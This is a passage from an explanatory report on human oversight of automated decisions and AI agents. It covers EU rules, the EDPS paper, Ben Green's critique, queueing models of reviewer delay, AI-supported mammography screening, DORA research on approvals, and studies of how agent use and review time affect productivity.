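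The AI Act would add a separate duty from December 2027, unless the scoring system is old enough to be exempt. The bank would have to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, even if it openly treats its refusals as automated.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor on real oversight

The EDPS paper on automated decisions, published in September 2025, is more useful for explaining why arrangements that look lawful can fail than for interpreting the law, which it expressly does not do. EDPS calls oversight meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible good effect, such as preventing harm or making outcomes fairer. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each decision meets neither standard.

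Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS would have organisations presume that the process is automated and design their safeguards accordingly. The bank would then no longer assume that the clerk's signature reflected a meaningful review and leave others to prove otherwise.

Most of the paper examines assumptions that tend to be wrong, such as the assumption that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their choices were significantly less accurate when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A bank that adds "refused because of high existing debt" to its screen might therefore make the clerk more willing to accept a mistake.

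Another assumption is that overseers know what to do. Courts in Spain's Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed them uncritically. A judge who doesn't know what a score means has little basis for overriding it.

The EDPS recommends practical measures that the legal tests mostly leave out, including stable jobs, reasonable hours, enough time for each review, and protection from reprisals for staff who override the system. It also warns against using oversight to justify a poor system. Some harm happens before any reviewer can act, as when a system wrongly picks someone out for arrest and an officer, who checks only after the arrest, may then release them.

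These recommendations are sensible but hard to enforce because they don't specify how much time is enough. The paper's cases are examples of failure chosen to illustrate its points, so they can't show how often oversight fails.

### Weapons

Military rules are even looser. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government says the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A person doesn't necessarily have to approve each target, because they can exercise judgement in deciding where, when and how to use the weapon.

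This flexibility allows for weapons such as a ship's missile defences, which may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. A commander exercises judgement by deciding when to switch them on. But if "appropriate" has no minimum, outsiders can't easily identify a breach. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

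There are still no international rules specifically for such weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing some, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

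### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, because they defer to algorithms or override them in the wrong cases. Green therefore concludes that relying on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms they couldn't otherwise defend, and shifts the blame for failures to front-line staff.

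Green would replace this with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't let a human reviewer excuse a bad system. Providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements such as those on accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. The Commission's draft guidelines also remove one incentive to add a token reviewer, because adding one doesn't change the system's category. The reply is weaker for the data protection laws, under which an organisation can still avoid its duties by adding a person whose involvement looks meaningful enough.

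The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too broad if it covers every task. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers in the Swedish trial, and in the bird experiment participants and the AI did better together than either did alone. But the evidence is much less encouraging when a reviewer's main job is to catch a usually reliable system's mistakes, which is the job most of these laws address. Measuring oversight, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* discusses, would partly meet Green's objection. The remaining disagreement is over timing. Green wants the evidence before an agency adopts the system, whereas a regulator could also test oversight already in use, after its failures have harmed some people.

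Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity, justifying a decision and taking responsibility for it. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their explanation even if this doesn't make loan decisions more accurate on average. This is a good argument for letting applicants talk to a loan officer, but it doesn't justify review by the clerk who spends ten seconds on a decision and never hears from the applicant.

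Institutional oversight can fail as well. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but an official misled the investigation and the scheme continued. Ministers with a budget to balance might also have approved the scheme after a public review. Still, before the department sent any letters, Green's proposal would have required it to show that averaged income was a sound basis for a debt and that people could realistically correct its mistakes. The second claim would have been hard to support, because only about 40% of people made contact in the department's own trials.

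## Whether oversight slows operations or speeds them up

Organisations often resist human review because it takes time. But "slower" can mean several things, and a check that makes one of them worse may improve another. For the insurer, there are four quantities to measure:

- Delay per action: how long a payment waits between the agent's proposal and the clerk's decision.
- Throughput: how many payments the insurer completes in a day.
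- Staff time: how many hours people spend on reviews.
- Time lost to errors: how many hours people spend tracing wrong payments, recovering money and redoing work.

If one clerk had to approve all 1,000 payments at two minutes each, the insurer would complete only 240 in an eight-hour day and would need five clerks to complete them all. If it reviews only the riskier 200, it can still complete all 1,000 with one clerk.

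### Why a busy reviewer causes long delays

A clerk who takes two minutes per payment can handle 30 an hour. The 200 riskier payments arrive at an average of 25 an hour, so the clerk has time to spare. Some payments still wait, because several may arrive together and the clerk can't use quiet spells to get ahead.

In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the mean time from a payment's arrival to the clerk's decision is

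1 ÷ (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of payments the clerk can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. At 25 arrivals an hour, that is a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. The review takes two of those minutes, and the payment spends the other ten waiting.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of the clerk's time spent on reviews | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
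| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

Raising arrivals from 25 to 29 an hour adds 16% to the clerk's work but makes the mean time five times as long. At 30 or more, the queue never stabilizes.

The model assumes that payments arrive at random and that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean time at 25 arrivals an hour would be seven minutes instead of 12. The formula gives a long-run average, so a clerk who starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter delays, especially at 29 arrivals an hour, where the queue takes many working days to reach its average length. Still, delays rise steeply in any queue of this kind as the reviewer runs out of spare time.

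Small changes to the review can therefore have large effects. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most effective approval screen added about 17 seconds to each decision compared with a plain prompt. If it added the same time to the insurer's reviews, the clerk could handle only about 26.3 payments an hour, and the mean time would rise from 12 minutes to about 46. In practice the clerk might keep up by reading less, which would lead to more missed errors instead of a longer queue.

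The insurer can shorten the queue by sending the clerk fewer payments. Cutting arrivals from 25 an hour to 20 halves the average time to a decision. If the insurer has several clerks, it can also have them share a queue. When five clerks have separate queues and each receives 25 payments an hour, the average time from a payment's arrival to a decision is 12 minutes. Sharing one queue cuts that to about three and a half minutes with the same total staff time, because no clerk sits idle while payments wait for a colleague.

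A 12-minute wait does no harm to a payment that goes out in the evening file, but it matters for urgent actions such as sending a tow truck.

### When a check saves staff time

Reviewing payments takes staff time, but so does recovering a wrong payment after it is sent. Suppose it takes an hour to trace a wrong payment and ask the garage to return the money, and ten minutes to sort out a stopped payment, whether or not the clerk was right to stop it. Suppose also that clerks catch 60% of wrong payments, as before, and wrongly stop 3% of correct ones.

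| Policy | Reviews | Sorting out stopped payments | Tracing wrong payments | Total staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 hours | 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Review the riskier 200 | 6.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 9.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| Review all 1,000 | 33.3 hours | 6.9 hours | 8.0 hours | 48.2 hours |

Reviewing only the riskier payments takes slightly less staff time than reviewing none, while reviewing every payment takes more than twice as much. Reviewing a riskier payment saves staff time if tracing a mistake takes more than about 51 minutes. For the 800 safer payments, tracing a mistake would have to take more than 32 hours for review to save time.

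Checks during a long task can save time for the same reason. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, they shortened tasks by an average of 13.54%. In general, a check is most likely to save time when errors are common, the reviewer usually spots them, and fixing an error later takes much longer than fixing it now.

### How AI reduced screening work in Sweden

The Swedish mammography trial described earlier, which compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists, is the best evidence that people can review less without missing more. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

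In the AI group, a program gave each woman's scans a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, a 45% cut, which is close to the 44% measured in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The 44% is a cut in readings, so the saving in hours may have been smaller if the high-risk scans took longer to read.

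Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The cancer percentages are out of all cancers found at screening or diagnosed before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last round).

The difference of nearly seven percentage points may overstate how many fewer cancers the AI group missed. Doctors later diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and some of the extra ones may have grown too slowly to cause symptoms for years, if ever. But the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which suggests that many of the extra cancers mattered.

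The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that low-risk cases can go without human review, because a radiologist read every scan. The insurer would go further by reviewing only 200 payments. In the Swedish trial, one radiologist could still catch a cancer that the program scored low, but nobody would review a wrong payment that the insurer's agent scored low unless it fell in a random sample.

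A large cut in the time spent on one task may also save little time overall. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates the effect of replacing one of the two readers in Norway's breast screening programme with AI. Radiologists at the country's breast centres spend only about 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so halving that would save 4.5% of their time, or 3.3 person-years a year across 16 centres.

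More false alarms could cancel even that saving. Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute for each reading and an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman called back for more tests. On those figures, the saving would disappear if the share called back rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. In Sweden, however, the programme called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, according to interim results summarised by Sánchez. The same rise of 0.2 percentage points in Norway would cancel only about an eighth of the saving.

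### Approval from outside the team

Software companies were arguing about approval steps long before AI agents existed. Many required a senior manager or a "change advisory board" to approve each change before it went live. DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, surveys software workers about how fast their organisations deliver changes and how often those changes fail.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that its 2019 research linked approval by people outside the team to slower delivery, and found no evidence that a more formal outside review went with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the earlier book *Accelerate*, by researchers from the same programme, which concludes that outside approval is worse than none. The book links it to slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures,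 with no difference in the share of changes that failed.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. If a board meets once a week, a change that is ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average, even if the board needs only ten minutes to discuss it. If the team then releases 20 changes together and something breaks, it has to work out which of the 20 was responsible. DORA's data supported the idea that heavy approval processes raise the failure rate this way.

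These are correlations from surveys, so they don't prove that the approvals caused the delays or did nothing to prevent failures. An organisation may add approvals because its changes keep failing, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to problems this way. If so, approvals would look less useful than they are, because the organisations that use them most would have had more failures to begin with.

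The findings also concern who should review a change and when, not whether anyone should. DORA recommends that another member of the team review each change during development, with automated tests to catch problems early. This prevents anyone from releasing their own work unchecked. The insurer's clerk, who knows the claims and reviews payments as they arrive, is closer to that colleague than to an outside board. A committee of senior managers that met every Friday to approve large payments would be much more like the arrangement DORA criticises.

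DORA's more recent work suggests that AI has made review a bigger part of the job. According to *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, DORA's 2025 report linked greater use of AI to both faster delivery and less stable software. The paper also describes an analysis of 1,110 written comments from Google's software engineers, many of whom said that AI let them write code faster but that they spent the time saved checking it. Some of the work also moved to colleagues, who still have to read every line of a very large change that an author can now produce in minutes.

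The comments don't measure how much time anyone gained or lost. They come from one company in the third quarter of 2025, and earlier survey questions may have influenced what people wrote about. Agents have also improved a lot since then. But work shifts from author to reviewer regardless of the code's quality, as long as somebody has to read it.

DORA's 2026 report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, offers a method for calculating the financial return on AI rather than a new test of approvals. Kodus' *DORA 2026*, a summary by a company that sells code review software, describes the report's worked example. In it, an organisation with 500 technical staff saves each developer about an hour a day. It releases 56 changes a year instead of 50, and 6% of them fail instead of 5%, so failures rise from 2.5 a year to about 3.4. Each failure takes four hours to fix, at $100,000 an hour,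 so the increase costs $344,000 a year. The figures are illustrative, but an organisation that counted only the time saved would miss this cost.

### How much faster auto mode makes developers

Anthropic says that, at organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted Claude Code's auto mode, the people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of code changes submitted for review and merging).

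Anthropic doesn't specify whether "ship" means that developers submitted these changes or that their teams merged them. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that teams merge AI-assisted pull requests at less than half the rate of human-written ones, so a developer could submit many more changes without getting many more of them into use.

Even merged changes can be a poor measure of delivery speed. In July 2025 Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Those who used AI coding assistants merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their organisations delivered software no faster, according to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Both Faros and LinearB, Lines's company, sell tools for the problems they describe, so their figures deserve some caution.

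The people who used auto mode had also chosen it. They may have been heavier users who already produced more, or had work that an agent can do for hours without guidance. Teams with thorough automated tests probably felt safer switching it on, and may release more changes anyway. A fairer test would assign developers to auto mode at random, count the merged changes still in use a few months later, and include the time colleagues spent reviewing them.

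Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If that came with only about 25% more pull requests, stopping for approval was probably not the main limit on developers' output. This is a rough inference because the two figures cover different groups of users.

Auto mode seems to help most when nobody is there to answer. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had asked for permission at 10:05 p.m., it might have waited all night for a decision that takes a few seconds. For such work, the wait for someone to see the request matters far more than the time the review takes.

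### Time spent managing agents

Agents at Anthropic often wait for people. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (October 2026) reported that for every hour employees worked, the agents they were directing worked six. They concluded that human attention now limits what agents can produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input.

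With 80% of a session spent waiting, doubling the agent's working speed would shorten the session by only 10%, while halving the wait would shorten it by 40%. However, besides waiting for approvals, an agent may be waiting for its next task while the employee is in a meeting or thinking about what to do. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so the wait is a problem only if it delays something people need.

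Employees couldn't remove the wait by reading everything more promptly. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read all the text that employees' agents produce, at 250 words a minute. A week's output would take 43 hours for finance and accounting staff and 424 hours for engineers and researchers, so neither group could finish it in a 40-hour week. Much of this text probably isn't worth reading, but employees have to decide which parts are. One engineer complained that agents present trivial requests as urgently as serious ones. A request that is holding up important work can then sit behind several less urgent ones.

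Anthropic's staff have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. This "meta-work" includes writing standing instructions, building monitoring screens and having one agent check another. It rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. These are shares of sessions, not working hours. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's rapid growth explains some of that increase, but the increase was still 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

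This work seems to have been worthwhile for Anthropic. The number of code changes per engineer rose fivefold in six months. To separate the effect of AI from other causes, the researchers compared 192 engineers who began using coding agents with 74 who hadn't yet. Output rose after engineers adopted the agents. The researchers also compared each engineer's agent-written and handwritten code from the same month and the same part of the project, and found no significant difference in how much was deleted or reversed within 90 days.

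That is better evidence than a simple comparison of users and non-users, but engineers still chose when to start using agents, and they may have started just as they took on work that suited agents. A count of code changes also rises if people split their work into smaller pieces. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and unusually skilled users, so other organisations should probably expect a smaller effect.

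### When work waits at the next step

Removing an approval step speeds up the whole process only if the next person has time for the extra work. Suppose a senior engineer can review 30 code changes a week and receives 24. If auto mode leads developers to submit 25% more, the engineer will receive 30 a week and have no spare time. The developers finish their part sooner, but their changes wait longer and longer for review.

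An organisation can find out where work is being delayed by recording when each piece arrives at a step, when someone starts on it and when they finish. If most of the time passes before anyone starts, faster agents won't help much. The organisation should also count finished work at the end of the process instead of output at each step. For example, approving a garage's payment at 2 p.m. instead of 4 p.m. doesn't get the garage paid any sooner if the bank receives the file at 5 p.m. either way.

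The insurer's refusals could run into the same problem. Suppose the agent prepares 40 refusal letters a day and a qualified assessor can review 42. The insurer then removes some earlier checks, and the agent prepares 50. The assessor can send only two more letters a day than before, and the backlog grows by eight letters a day. If removing the checks also leaves more mistakes in the letters, each letter takes longer to review, and the insurer could end up sending fewer than before.
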